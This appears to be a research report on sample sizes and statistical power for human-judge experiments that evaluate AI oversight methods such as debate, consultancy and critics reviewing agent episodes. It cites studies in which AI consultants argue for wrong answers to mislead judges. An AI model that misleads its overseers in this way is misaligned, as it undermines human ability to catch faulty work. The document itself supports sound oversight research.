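In one sense, skilled judges make a study more sensitive. The thresholds in the table fall as the baseline rises because right-or-wrong results vary less when nearly all of them are right. Detecting a 5-point gain takes about 1,565 episodes per condition from a 50% baseline, 1,130 from 74% and 435 from 90%.

However, the room for improvement shrinks faster than the threshold. Judges who start at 50% can gain up to 50 points, while those who start at 90% can gain at most 10. This ceiling effect is easiest to see when the gain is expressed as the share of the judges' mistakes that a method must remove.

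| Episodes per condition | Mistakes to remove from a 50% baseline | Mistakes to remove from a 74% baseline | Highest baseline at which a perfect method is detectable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 79% | more than all | 69% |
| 30 | 67% | 94% | 78% |
| 50 | 53% | 78% | 86% |
| 100 | 39% | 59% | 93% |

The last column comes from the same formula, with the new method's accuracy set to 100%. If judges in the comparison condition are right more than 86% of the time, a study with 50 episodes per condition can't reliably detect any improvement.

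Halving the number of mistakes would be a great success in most oversight settings. The number of episodes needed to detect that improvement rises with the judges' baseline accuracy, from 58 per condition at 50% to 145 at 74% and 435 at 90%.

The true ceiling on judge accuracy is usually below 100%. Michael and colleagues estimated that judges in their experiment could reach at most about 92.5%. From a baseline of 74%, the largest possible gain is therefore 18.5 points, less than the 20 points that 50 episodes per condition can detect. Detecting a method that raised judges to that ceiling would take 63 episodes per condition.

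Part of the gap comes from mistakes that no method of oversight could prevent. Michael and colleagues traced 13% of the wrong judgments in human debates to bad questions, which rested on a false assumption or had a plainly wrong official answer. In 26% of the wrong judgments that Khan and colleagues examined in AI debates, the correct answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. In 4%, the judge selected the wrong answer by accident.

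For agent episodes, errors in the verdicts used as ground truth lower the maximum score in the same way. If 10% of those verdicts are wrong, a perfect judge scores 90%, so a measured baseline of 74% leaves room for a gain of only 16 points.

The number of episodes needed also depends on the judges. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, every judge in the top half was right in at least 90% of human debates. A later study that hired only judges like these and compared a new method with debate would need at least 74 episodes per condition to detect a gain, even if the new method were perfect.

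The same limit appears in other fields. *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (2026) reports an experiment that measures the size of an error on a logarithmic scale. The researchers estimated power by simulation, using the same analysis they applied to the real data. For one comparison in the harder setting, the minimum detectable effect was 0.38 but the baseline error was only 0.28, so the design could not have reliably detected even a complete correction of the error.

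*With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (2020) examined claims of progress on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tests for AI models. On the three smallest tests, the average reported improvement was well below the estimated minimum detectable effect. Models were already so accurate on many of the tests that only a large further improvement would have been detectable. The paper suggests using larger test sets.

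### How many episodes a given gain requires

Solving the formula for the number of episodes gives the next table. The costs again assume four-hour reviews at $150 an hour, so each additional episode per condition adds two reviews and $1,200.

| Gain to detect | Episodes per condition from 50% | From 74% | Cost of the reviews from 74% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 points | 58 | 29 | $35,000 |
| 20 points | 93 | 52 | $62,000 |
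| 15 points | 170 | 105 | $126,000 |
| 10 points | 388 | 260 | $312,000 |
| 5 points | 1,565 | 1,130 | $1,356,000 |

Detecting a 10-point gain from a 74% baseline therefore takes 520 reviews, or 2,080 hours, which is a full working year for one person. Detecting a 5-point gain takes 2,260 reviews, or about 9,000 hours. Ten specialists who each reviewed one episode a day would need 226 working days to complete those 2,260 reviews.

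These costs cover only the judges. If two experts also spent four hours each per episode establishing the correct verdict, the study of a 10-point gain would need another 4,160 hours. That would add $624,000 and bring the total cost to about $936,000.

A study might run out of suitable episodes before it runs out of money. Running 520 episodes on the 31 long tasks in METR's suite would require about 17 attempts at each task. Attempts at the same task have much in common, so it would no longer be safe to assume that every episode provides independent information.

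Short episodes cost less to review. Annotators in *Counsel* spent 20 minutes per customer-service episode. At that rate, the 520 reviews would cost $26,000 and the 2,260 reviews $113,000, so a study of short episodes could afford to look for a 10-point gain, and perhaps a 5-point gain. But the result may not hold for long episodes, because a method that helps someone read a brief record may not help them find an early mistake in a very long one.

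### Which reported gains would a small study have found?

For each published gain, the next table gives the chance that a new study with 30 or 50 independent judgments per condition would find a significant difference if the reported accuracies are the true ones. The last column gives the number of judgments per condition needed for an 80% chance.

| Reported comparison | Accuracy | Chance with 30 | Chance with 50 | Needed for 80% |
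|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues, debate against question and answers only | 60% → 88% | 71% | 90% | 38 |
| Rahman and colleagues, judges with low initial confidence | 56% → 77% | 38% | 58% | 84 |
| Recchia and colleagues, chat against unaided answers | 55% → 71% | 25% | 38% | 142 |
| Rahman and colleagues, mainstream judges | 56% → 71% | 23% | 35% | 157 |
| *AgentGUI*, questions about episodes | 80% → 93% | 31% | 48% | 108 |
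| Michael and colleagues, human experts | 74% → 84% | 15% | 23% | 260 |
| Khan and colleagues, debate against consultancy | 78% → 88% | 17% | 26% | 221 |
| Rahman and colleagues, all judges | 60% → 70% | 13% | 18% | 349 |
| Carro and colleagues, after the session | 49% → 58% | 10% | 14% | about 500 |
| *HANSEL* | 75% → 82% | 10% | 14% | about 520 |
| Rahman and colleagues, sceptical judges | 64% → 69% | 7% | 8% | about 1,580 |
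| Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 73% → 77% | 7% | 8% | about 1,700 |
| Recchia and colleagues, opposing arguments before a chat | 69% → 73% | 6% | 7% | about 2,020 |

With 50 judgments per condition, a study would reliably detect only one of these gains, the 28-point advantage of debate over seeing only the question and the two answers. With 30, it would miss even this gain about three times in ten. The baseline in this comparison is also very weak, at 60% accuracy.

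The next largest gap comes from a subgroup in Rahman and colleagues' study, the judges with low confidence before the session. Among them, 76.7% were right after debate and 56.4% after consultancy (p = 0.02). A study with 50 such judgments per condition would detect this 20-point gap only 58% of the time. The gap may also be partly luck, since it is the largest of three. The other two were 10 points among moderately confident judges and 7 points among the most confident.

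With 50 judgments, the chance of detecting debate's advantage over consultancy in a whole sample is between 14% and 26%. A researcher who repeated any of these four experiments at that size would probably not detect the advantage, even if the published result were exactly right.

A study that collects one verdict per episode would need 108 episodes per condition to detect a gain the size of the 13-point one in *AgentGUI*, at a cost of about $130,000 in four-hour reviews. That gain looks easier to detect than the others because it starts from a higher baseline, where results vary less. But *AgentGUI* asked participants questions about what had happened in an episode, not for a verdict on it.

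The two studies of finished agent episodes, near the bottom of the table, reported gains that a study with 50 judgments per condition would have an 8% and a 14% chance of detecting. A method with no effect would produce a false positive 5% of the time, so a study of that size would barely distinguish a method with these gains from a useless one.

Results with model judges suggest larger gains are possible. In Elasky and colleagues' experiments, the largest estimated gain in accuracy from a critic's opening message was about 17 points. If people gained as much from a 74% baseline, a study with 50 episodes per condition would detect the gain 61% of the time. For an 80% chance, it would need 78 episodes per condition, or about $94,000 in reviews. This is the most favourable case the evidence supports, and two of the five pairs of models in those experiments showed little or no gain.

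### Thresholds that other researchers have published

*The Paradox of Robustness* (Chun and Elkins, 2026) provides a check on these figures. It tested whether emotional stories sway language models that must apply fixed rules, for example when deciding on a loan. With 20 runs of each prompt per condition, it reported a minimum detectable effect of 44 points. This matches the shortcut of 2.80 standard errors if both conditions have the variance of a 50% rate. The full formula gives a similar 40 points, and Fisher's exact test gives 42.

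Goel and Gurevych (2026), in *Capable but Careless*, report lower thresholds. They measured how often computer-use agents disclose personal information to the wrong people, and listed detectable differences of 17.2 points for 50 scenarios and 23.4 points for 24. Their standardised thresholds equal 2.80/√n, which is correct for comparing one share with a fixed value. But they name a two-proportion test, which compares two shares that each have sampling error, so its standardised threshold is 41% higher.

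Their figures in percentage points correspond to a baseline of about 65%. At that baseline, the two-proportion formula gives a minimum detectable gain of 23 points for two independent groups of 50 episodes and 31 points for groups of 24. Every agent in their main comparison faced the same scenarios, which can lower the threshold by an amount that depends on how similarly the agents behave. Anyone who uses a published threshold should therefore check whether it applies to one group or two.

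### Comparison with human preference judgments

The preference tests Lee studied compare a single share with 50%, so they need fewer judgments. Lee gives the number for 90% power as about 2.63/δ², where δ is the distance of the true share from 50%. For the 80% power used here, it is about 1.96/δ².

With 50 judgments, a preference test can distinguish a 70% preference from an even split, a margin of 20 points. The corresponding oversight experiment, with 50 judgments in each of two conditions, can detect only gains of at least 27 points from a 50% baseline. If all 100 judgments went into one preference test, it could detect a margin of 14 points. The preference test is more sensitive because its comparison value, 50%, is known in advance and has no sampling error.

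However, a 64% preference rate does not mean that a model is 14 points more accurate, and the preferred response may even be wrong. Preference tests therefore can't replace oversight experiments, but they show how much easier it can be to detect a difference in another kind of human evaluation.

Small differences between models take many judgments to detect. Lee studied 34 pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote between two models' responses, and used only pairs with at least 200 clear votes. Half of the pairs had margins of 32 points or more, which take only about 26 judgments to detect with 90% power. Six pairs (17.6%) had margins of 10 points or less. Their median margin was about 7 points, which takes about 500 judgments to detect. Among comparisons of code written by different models, 41% were within 10 points.

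Most gains in oversight experiments are more like the difference within a close pair than within a typical pair. Assisted and unassisted judges are often the same kind of person looking at the same kind of work, so there is less reason to expect a 30-point difference between them than between a strong and a weak model.

Lee recommends a pilot of 30 to 100 judgments to estimate the margin before the main study. If the estimate is 5 points or less, a reliable test will need about a thousand judgments. In that case, Lee advises switching to a more controlled set of tasks or reporting the comparison as underpowered. But the pilot's estimate is rough. Lee's figure of 731 judgments assumes a 56% share in a pilot of 50, and the 95% interval around that share is about 42% to 70%. If the true share were 70%, 66 judgments would be enough, and if it were 50%, there would be no difference to detect.

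Pilots of oversight methods are even less precise because they must estimate two accuracies. With 30 episodes per condition and accuracies near 74%, the standard error of the difference is about 11 points, so a measured gain of 10 points is compatible with a true gain of 30 points and with a loss of 10. Such a pilot costs $36,000 at four hours per review, and its estimate is too imprecise to determine whether the main study needs 30 episodes per condition or several hundred.

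## How much do repeated judgments of the same episodes add?

Repeated judgments add much less than the same number of judgments of new episodes. Researchers who run short of suitable long episodes could ask several people to review each one. If four people judge each of 30 episodes in a condition, the study collects 120 judgments for that condition. Assuming a plausible correlation between judgments of the same episode, these carry as much information as 48 independent judgments. Adding more judges per episode could never raise that figure above 60.

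### Why judgments of one episode resemble each other

Some episodes are harder to judge than others. Almost every judge will notice if an agent's program crashes on its last step, but almost every judge may miss an early mistake hidden by hundreds of plausible later steps. Once one person has misjudged such an episode, a second person's mistake adds little new information.

The intraclass correlation measures this resemblance. It is the share of the variation in judges' results that comes from differences between episodes, and it equals the correlation between two judgments of the same episode. If each episode has its own probability pᵢ of a correct judgment, and p is the average of these probabilities, then:

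intraclass correlation = variance of pᵢ / (p(1 − p))

The correlation between judgments of the same episode is 0 if every episode is equally hard, and 1 if the judges of an episode are always all right or all wrong. When average accuracy is 50%, a correlation of 0.5 could mean that judges are right 85% of the time on half of the episodes and 15% of the time on the other half. Two judges of the same episode would then be both right or both wrong 75% of the time, compared with 50% if their results were unrelated.

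### The design effect

The design effect is the factor by which this resemblance inflates the variance of the measured accuracy. Suppose m people judge an episode, each result has variance v, and any two results have correlation r. The variance of their sum has m terms of size v, one for each judgment, and m(m − 1) terms of size r × v, one for each ordered pair. The total is m × v × [1 + (m − 1)r]. Independent judgments would give m × v, so:

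design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Dividing the number of judgments by the design effect gives the effective sample size, which is the number of independent judgments that would carry the same information. For 30 episodes per condition, four judges per episode and a correlation of 0.5:

1. The design effect is 1 + 3 × 0.5 = 2.5.
2. The effective sample size is 120 / 2.5 = 48.
3. From a 50% baseline, 48 independent judgments per condition can reliably detect a gain of about 27 percentage points. With 120, the figure would be 18.

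The table extends the example to other numbers of judges, with the same four-hour reviews at $150 an hour as before.

| Judges per episode | Judgments per condition | Effective sample size | Detectable gain from 50% | From 74% | Cost of the reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | 30 | 33 points | 24 points | $36,000 |
| 2 | 60 | 40 | 29 points | 22 points | $72,000 |
| 4 | 120 | 48 | 27 points | 21 points | $144,000 |
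| 10 | 300 | 55 | 26 points | 20 points | $360,000 |
| No limit | No limit | 60 | 25 points | 19 points | No limit |

The second judge helps more than any later one, but it doubles the cost and lowers the minimum detectable gain by 2 to 4 points. A study with 48 episodes per condition and one judge per episode would cost $57,600 and could detect the same 27-point gain as the four-judge design. Spending the full $144,000 on 120 different episodes per condition would lower the minimum detectable gain to 18 points.

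Adding judges can raise the effective sample size only up to the number of episodes divided by the correlation between judgments of the same episode, here 30 / 0.5 = 60. With enough judges, researchers would know almost exactly how hard each episode is, but they would still have only 30 episodes, which might by chance be easier or harder than those in the other condition.

The Microsoft study of computer-use agents had 12 people judge the same eight episodes. If judgments of the same episode have a correlation of 0.5, the study's 96 judgments are equivalent to about 15 independent ones for estimating how accurately people judge such episodes in general. Adding more people could not raise that number above 16. A comparison between conditions loses less precision if the same episodes appear in both.

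### How closely people agree about agent episodes

The example's correlation of 0.5 is an assumption, and agreement between people who judged real episodes gives a rough check on it. Pairs of outside annotators working for Rosset and colleagues gave the same verdict on 79.6% of 103 web-browsing episodes before they saw the automatic verifier's reasoning (Cohen's kappa of 0.57).

Neither figure is the intraclass correlation that a power calculation requires. Raw agreement can be high simply because most verdicts fall in one category. In Jarmak's example, two graders agree on 90% of cases, both passing the work in 85% and both failing it in 5%. Chance alone would produce 82% agreement, so kappa is only about 0.44.

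Kappa has a different problem, because it measures how much judges agree on verdicts, not how correlated their errors are. Suppose half of the episodes are faulty, and two judges are each right 90% of the time and err independently. They would agree on 82% of episodes because both are usually right, giving a kappa of 0.64, but their errors would be uncorrelated.

The raw agreement can be converted if the judges' accuracy is known. With only two possible verdicts, people who agree are both right or both wrong, and when they disagree exactly one of them is right. Two independent judges with accuracy p would disagree on a share 2p(1 − p) of episodes, which gives:

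intraclass correlation = 1 − observed disagreement / (2p(1 − p))

Two judges who were each 74% accurate and made independent errors would disagree on 38.5% of episodes. The annotators disagreed on 20.4%, so at that accuracy the correlation between their errors would be about 0.47. The correlation would be 0.36 at 80% accuracy and almost zero at 88%.

The annotators' true accuracy is uncertain, but they reversed 16.6% of their verdicts after seeing the verifier's reasoning. If the reversed verdicts were their only mistakes, their original accuracy was about 83% and the correlation was about 0.26. If they also made mistakes they didn't correct, the correlation was probably higher.

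A correlation between about 0.25 and 0.5 is therefore reasonable for planning, and the worked example uses the upper end. At 0.25, the 120 judgments count as 69 independent ones, and adding more judgments of the same episodes could raise that to at most 120. The minimum detectable gain from a 50% baseline is 23 points, well above the 18 points for independent judgments. This range comes from ordinary web tasks, and long technical episodes may differ more in difficulty.

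Annotators agreed less about how well the agent had worked than about whether the agent had succeeded, giving the same verdict on the quality of its process for 72.8% of episodes (kappa 0.45). A second opinion adds more on questions where people disagree more, but those questions also lack a firm correct answer to score a judge against.

### Why power can stop short of 100%

The same limit applies to any experiment that samples both people and the items they respond to. Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) derived the power of such designs for psychology in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor*. Their participants correspond to judges, and their targets, such as faces or words, correspond to episodes.

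When the number of items is fixed, adding participants usually raises power only to a limit below 100%. That limit depends on the size of the effect, the number of items, and how much of the variation comes from the items. Power approaches 100% as participants are added if they are the only source of random variation.

Judd and colleagues give an example with a standardised effect of 0.5, which is about 25 percentage points when accuracy is near 50%. Each condition has its own items, and 30% of the variation comes from differences between items. By their formula, an experiment with 32 items in total cannot have more than about 70% power, however many participants it has. With eight items, the limit is about 20%.

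In the example with 30 episodes per condition and a correlation of 0.5, even an unlimited number of judges can't raise power above about 61% for a true gain of 20 points from a 50% baseline, or above 19% for a true gain of 10 points. A team would probably miss the smaller gain and would find the larger one only slightly more often than not.

Experiments with few items are common. Judd and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of research on detecting deception, a task close to oversight, in which the average study had 80 participants but only 12 targets. They suggest researchers may mistakenly think power depends mainly on the number of participants.

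Ignoring the resemblance between judgments of the same episode also produces false positives. In *Treating stimuli as a random factor in social psychology* (2012), the same three psychologists noted that analyses seldom account for the sampling of stimuli, despite many warnings. In the worked example, a test that treated the 120 judgments as independent would underestimate the standard error by a factor of √2.5, or about 1.6. It would then find a significant difference in about 22% of experiments where the method has no effect, instead of the intended 5%.

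Judd and colleagues offer several rules for spending a fixed number of responses:

- If people and items vary about equally, it usually helps more to enlarge whichever sample is smaller. With 300 of one and 10 of the other, 10 more of the scarce kind are worth far more than 10 more of the plentiful kind.
- Giving each person different items is always more powerful than giving everyone the same ones. If 30 people give 15 responses each, the shared design uses 15 items and the separate design uses 450.
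- If 450 items are too many, researchers can split the people into groups. Three groups of 10 people, each with its own 15 items, use 45 items without asking anyone for more responses.

Researchers can also reduce the variation by choosing items of similar difficulty, which raises power but limits the result to items of that kind. For example, an oversight study that used only episodes of medium difficulty would not show whether the method helps with the hardest episodes, where oversight matters most.

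### Some judges are better than others

Judgments by the same person also resemble each other, because people differ in skill. In the debate experiment by Michael and colleagues, the two best judges were right in all 36 human debates they judged between them, but this may be partly luck. If each judged 18 debates, an average judge, who is right 84% of the time, would have about a one in 20 chance of doing as well. The study had 19 participants, which makes it more likely that someone would do so by chance.

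The regression in which Michael and colleagues allowed for differences in skill also estimated how widely skill varied in each set-up. Those variances correspond to the following correlations between two judgments by the same person:

| Set-up | Approximate correlation |
|---|---|
| Human debate | 0.03 |
| Human consultancy | 0.09 |
| AI debate | 0.12 |
| AI consultancy | 0.3 |

These conversions are rough, because each set-up had only 76 to 155 sessions. They suggest that who the judge was mattered little in human debates but a lot with AI consultants. One possible reason is that some judges had learned how to expose a consultant arguing for the wrong answer. In feedback sessions, participants shared tactics such as confronting the consultant with the case for the opposite answer.

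A small correlation among the same judge's judgments can matter when each judge reviews many episodes. If the 154 human debates were spread evenly over 19 judges, each would judge about eight, and a correlation of 0.03 would reduce the effective sample size to about 130. At 0.09, a judge who reviewed 30 episodes would provide about as much information as eight independent judgments.

When episodes and judges both vary, their effects add up. Following the formulas of Judd and colleagues, the effective sample size for one condition is:

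1 / effective sample size = a / E + b / J + (1 − a − b) / N

Here E is the number of episodes, J the number of judges and N the number of judgments. The symbol a stands for the correlation between judgments of the same episode, and b for the correlation between judgments by the same person. The formula assumes that the judgments are spread evenly and that the other condition has its own episodes and judges.

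With 30 episodes, 120 judgments, a correlation of 0.5 for episodes and one of 0.09 for judges, the number of people makes a large difference:

- If four people each review all 30 episodes, the 120 judgments count as about 23.
- If 12 people each review 10 episodes, they count as about 36.
- If 40 people each review three episodes, they count as about 45.

A study gets less information from 120 judgments by four specialists than from 30 people who each judge one episode, all different. When the same specialists work in both conditions, much of the difference in skill between them cancels out.

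### Debates on the same question

In Michael and colleagues' data on repeated questions, differences between questions appear not to matter. If some questions were much harder than others, results would vary less within a question than overall. In human debates, the variance was 0.15 within questions and 0.13 overall, so there is no sign that judgments of the same question are correlated.

This is weak evidence about reviews of agent episodes. The study averaged only 1.45 human debates per question, so it could hardly have detected a moderate correlation. Even a correlation of 0.5 would have reduced the effective sample only from 154 debates to about 126. Each session on a repeated question was also a new debate, so the arguments and quotations could differ, whereas judges of the same agent episode all read the same record.

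### When a second judge is worth the cost

If a program can score each episode and more episodes are available, it is a better use of money to have one judge review each episode. A single review costs $600 and gives one independent judgment. At a correlation of 0.5, two reviews of the same episode cost $1,200 and are worth 1.33 independent judgments, or $900 per independent judgment.

The comparison changes if experts must establish the correct verdict, because two experts who spend four hours each add $1,200 to the cost of every episode, however many people judge it. The table shows the resulting cost per effective judgment.

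| Judges per episode | Total cost per episode | Cost per effective judgment, correlation 0.5 | Correlation 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $1,800 | $1,800 | $1,800 |
| 2 | $2,400 | $1,800 | $1,500 |
| 3 | $3,000 | $2,000 | $1,500 |
| 4 | $3,600 | $2,250 | $1,575 |

A second judge therefore adds no net cost at a correlation of 0.5 and reduces the cost by about a sixth at 0.25. Using four judges is never the cheapest option in these examples.

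Researchers can estimate the correlation in a pilot only if at least two people judge some of the same episodes, and the estimate will be rough. If two people reviewed the same 30 episodes and the measured correlation was 0.5, the 95% interval would run from about 0.2 to 0.7. With four judges per episode, that range gives design effects from 1.6 to 3.1, so the 120 judgments could be equivalent to anywhere from 39 to 75 independent ones.

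## How far can a better design lower the threshold?

With 50 episodes per condition and judges who are right 74% of the time without help, a better design can lower the smallest detectable gain from 20 percentage points to between 16 and 19. Under very favourable assumptions it falls to about 11 points, slightly more than the advantage of debate over consultancy in the published studies. All figures below again assume 80% power, a two-sided 5% significance level and four-hour reviews at $150 an hour.

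### The same episodes in both conditions

In a paired design, one person reviews an episode with help and another reviews the same episode without it. A hard episode is hard for both of them, so its difficulty largely drops out of the comparison. Jarmak gives the variance of the average difference between two sets of results, x and y, on n shared items:

variance = (s_x² + s_y² − 2 Cov(x, y)) / n

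Here s_x² and s_y² are the variances of the two sets. The covariance, Cov(x, y), is positive when people tend to be right about the same episodes, which reduces the uncertainty. It is zero when the episodes are separate.

In a paired comparison, the two judges must see the same record. Two runs of an agent on one task may contain different faults, so they don't form a pair. Jarmak rejected the pairing in one planned experiment because the two systems shared a task label but received different versions of the code.

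The usual test for right-or-wrong verdicts is McNemar's, published in 1947. It uses only the discordant pairs, the episodes on which one judge was right and the other wrong, because the other episodes give no evidence about which condition is better. If help made no difference, each discordant pair would be equally likely to favour either condition, so the exact version of the test compares these pairs with tosses of a fair coin, as *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) explains.

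The probability that six coin tosses all land the same way is 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 3.1%, and for five tosses it is 6.3%. A significant result therefore needs at least six discordant pairs, however many episodes the study contains, and if there are only six, they must all go in the same direction.

### How many pairs a 10-point gain requires

The number of episodes needed depends on the gain and on how often the two verdicts differ:

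n = [ 1.960 √ψ + 0.842 √(ψ − Δ²) ]² / Δ²

- ψ: the share of episodes that produce discordant pairs
- Δ: the true gain in accuracy

*Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which compares ways of helping a model answer questions about videos, reports a minimum detectable effect of 8.5 points with 37 discordant pairs among 200 questions. The formula gives the same figure.

The table shows that detecting a gain from 74% to 84% takes fewer episodes as the verdicts agree more often. The last column gives the chance that a study with 50 episodes per condition would detect the gain.

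| Design | Verdicts that help corrects / spoils | Episodes needed | Cost of the reviews | Chance with 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate episodes | not applicable | 260 per condition | $312,000 | 23% |
| Same episodes, 20% discordant | 15% / 5% | 155 | $186,000 | 35% |
| Same episodes, 12% discordant | 11% / 1% | 92 | $110,000 | 53% |

The 20% row is realistic, because Rosset and colleagues' two outside annotators disagreed at about that rate even though they worked in the same way. With the correlations of 0.25 to 0.5 estimated from their verdicts, 18% to 26% of pairs would be discordant here, and the study would need 136 to 199 episodes.

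Experiments with models can have lower discordant shares. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, observed shares between 5% and 20%, but they gave one model two versions of the same application, differing in a single attribute. Two people reading a long record have many more reasons to disagree.

Researchers must guess the discordant share before they can size the study. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* predicted it from earlier models' answers on a public leaderboard, but oversight research has no such archive. *Blinded sample size review for McNemar's test* (2026) describes an alternative from clinical trials, in which researchers count the discordant pairs partway through, without looking at which treatment they favour, and then recalculate the sample size.

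### What pairing does for 50 episodes

If judgments of the same episode have a correlation of 0.5, an experiment with 50 episodes judged in both conditions can detect a gain of about 16 points from a 74% baseline. At a correlation of 0.25, the smallest detectable gain is 19 points, barely better than the 20 points for separate episodes. Using the exact test raises each figure by up to one point.

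Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026), in *Qistas*, calculated the exact test's power for 50 pairs while planning a study of whether language models treat social groups equally. They asked how one-sided the discordant pairs must be for 80% power:

- With 6 discordant pairs, the split must be 96:4, a difference of about 11 points across all 50 episodes.
- With 15, it must be 84:16, or about 20 points.
- With 25, it must be 77:23, or about 27 points.

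The first figure is too optimistic because the calculation treats the number of discordant pairs as fixed, when it varies by chance. If help corrects 12% of the verdicts and spoils none, an average of 6 of the 50 pairs are discordant. But 44% of such studies would have five or fewer, too few for the exact test to reach significance. For 80% power, help must correct about 15% of the verdicts even if it spoils none. The minimum detectable effect for a paired study of 50 episodes with this test is therefore at least about 15 points.

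A less strict version of the test lowers that limit a little. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* compares several versions and finds that the exact test has considerably less power than the others. One of the others, the mid-p test, counts only half the probability of the observed split, so five one-sided pairs are enough and the limit falls to about 13 points. The exact test is also less likely to detect small gains. It would find the table's 10-point gain only 24% of the time, compared with 35% for the ordinary large-sample version used in the table.

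Pairing saves more when experts must establish the correct verdicts, because a paired study needs half as many labelled episodes. If labelling costs $1,200 per episode, a study with 50 separate episodes per condition costs $180,000 in total. The same money pays for 75 paired episodes, enough to detect a gain of 13 to 16 points.

### Why one person cannot judge an episode twice

Having a single judge review each episode in both conditions would also remove differences in skill between people. But someone who has spent four hours on a record remembers it. If the first review uncovered a fault, the second verdict will be right whether or not help is available. If the judge accepted faulty work the first time, they may repeat the verdict. Reversing the order for half the episodes doesn't solve this, because what a judge learns with help carries over into the unaided review.

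Carro and colleagues' before-and-after design needs only one judge per episode. But it assumes that a second look without help would change nothing, and it measures the effect of help given after a judge has formed an opinion rather than help from the start.

The two judgments in a pair should therefore come from different people. Some discordant pairs will then reflect differences in skill, but these differences largely balance out if every judge works in both conditions, on different episodes.

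### Scores instead of verdicts

Judges can also give a quality score or a probability that the work is correct, and researchers can record how long the review took. The standard test for such outcomes compares two averages. Its detectable effect is about 0.9 standard deviations with 20 episodes per condition, 0.7 with 30, 0.6 with 50 and 0.4 with 100.

Verdicts have nearly the same standardised threshold as scores, since the 20-point difference that 50 verdicts can detect is also a little under 0.6 standard deviations. A score therefore helps only if the method shifts it by more standard deviations than it shifts the verdict.

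This happens when a verdict does not record how close the judge came to the other answer. Suppose judges' confidence in the correct verdict follows a bell curve, and the verdict records only whether that confidence is above a cut-off. At 74% accuracy, average confidence is 0.64 standard deviations above the cut-off. Raising that average by 0.57 standard deviations would increase accuracy to 89%, a gain of 15 points. The table applies this conversion to other sample sizes.

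| Episodes per condition | Score, separate episodes | Equivalent accuracy gain | Score, same episodes | Equivalent accuracy gain | Verdict, separate episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.91 | 20 points | 0.66 | 16 points | out of reach |
| 30 | 0.74 | 18 points | 0.53 | 14 points | 24 points |
| 50 | 0.57 | 15 points | 0.40 | 11 points | 20 points |
| 100 | 0.40 | 11 points | 0.28 | 8 points | 15 points |

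The columns for the same episodes assume a correlation of 0.5 between the two judges' scores. They agree with the figures of Alseelawi and Aljumaily, who give detectable effects of about 0.45 for 40 pairs and 0.28 for 100. Their figure for 100 rises to 0.32 when two pairs share each prompt template. The detectable effect would also rise in an oversight study that took several episodes from each task.

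The gain depends on whether scores vary by degree and track correctness. Judges who answer only 0% or 100% give no more information than a verdict. Jarmak warns that agents' results may split between complete success and early failure, which makes standard power formulas unreliable. Judges' scores could split in the same way.

Confidence can also rise when judges are wrong, as it did in the Microsoft study. Researchers would have to score the probability against the known answer, so that misplaced confidence lowers the score. The score might then correctly show no gain.

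Review time is easier to measure, as the significant time saving in *HANSEL* showed, but faster reviews are not evidence of better ones.

### Adjusting for difficulty

If researchers cannot pair episodes, they can estimate each episode's difficulty beforehand and adjust for it in the analysis. If the estimate explains 10% of the variation in judges' results, the threshold for 50 episodes per condition falls from 20 to 19 points. If it explains 25%, the threshold falls to 18.

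Adjusting for an estimate of each episode's difficulty can remove only the variation that comes from differences between episodes. If judgments of the same episode have correlations of 0.25 to 0.5, even a perfect estimate would leave a threshold between 15 and 18 points. Pairing removes the same variation without having to predict it, so adjustment adds little to a paired study. Adjustment also assumes that something known in advance, such as an episode's length or a model judge's verdict, predicts where people go wrong. An estimate based on the study's own verdicts would be circular.

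Moving reviews to more informative episodes might also lower the threshold. However, Lee proves that in preference tests, no way of distributing the judgments substantially improves the chance of detecting differences between models when those differences are spread evenly over many kinds of prompt. The same limit probably applies to oversight experiments.

### Stopping early

A study can stop early once its results are clear, provided that the stopping rule is fixed in advance and strict enough to keep false alarms at 5%. Arcuschin and colleagues used the O'Brien–Fleming rule, which requires very strong evidence at the first checks and less at later ones. They also dropped comparisons that had almost no chance of becoming significant. Together, the two rules reduced the number of model calls by about a third.

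A small human study would save less. With one check after half of the reviews, the O'Brien–Fleming rule requires a p-value of about 0.005 to stop there. If the true gain equals the study's minimum detectable effect, the study stops halfway about 21% of the time, which saves 10% of its reviews on average. Researchers could use that saving to raise the maximum from 50 to 55 episodes per condition, which lowers the threshold from 20 to about 19 points.

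The rule for stopping hopeless comparisons would never apply in an experiment with 50 episodes and 20% discordance, which produces about 10 discordant pairs. Arcuschin and colleagues used the rule only after 25. Early stopping also depends on verdicts arriving in sequence, so it saves nothing if ten specialists review in parallel and finish in the same week.

### Pooling studies across laboratories

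Four laboratories that each review 50 episodes per condition would together have 200 per condition, enough to detect a gain of about 11 points. Detecting a 10-point gain would require just over five times as many episodes as one laboratory reviews. Both estimates assume that the method has the same effect in every laboratory.

Laboratories use different tools, judges and agents, so the true gain is unlikely to be the same in all of them. If it varies between laboratories with a standard deviation of 5 points, the threshold for detecting the average gain with four laboratories rises from 11 to about 13 points. With a standard deviation of 10 points, the threshold rises to 18, and adding episodes in the same four laboratories could not bring it below 14. Laboratories that want to pool their results therefore benefit most from agreeing on a common protocol beforehand.

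Pooling also combines the faults of the separate studies, and the larger sample can make a wrong result look more certain. In *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?*, one method led by 4.7 points over three pooled sets of 200 questions (p = 0.0017). On two of those sets, the software had silently failed to add the speech transcripts that the method was supposed to supply, and the researchers had developed the method on the third. Outside the development set, the lead shrank to 1.6 points (p = 0.24), and with the missing transcripts supplied, the method trailed by 3 points.

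### Testing on short tasks first

Using short episodes lowers the threshold the most. At 20 minutes per review, $60,000 buys 600 episodes per condition, enough to detect a gain of about 7 points. Applying that result to long records assumes that the gain carries over, which only a study of long episodes could test.

Results from models show that an effect can depend heavily on the material. In the same video study, placing a transcript before the question raised the models' accuracy by 2.8 points on one collection (p = 0.055), made no difference on a second and lowered accuracy by 13 points on a third. The third collection was silent surveillance footage, and the transcription software had mostly invented the words.

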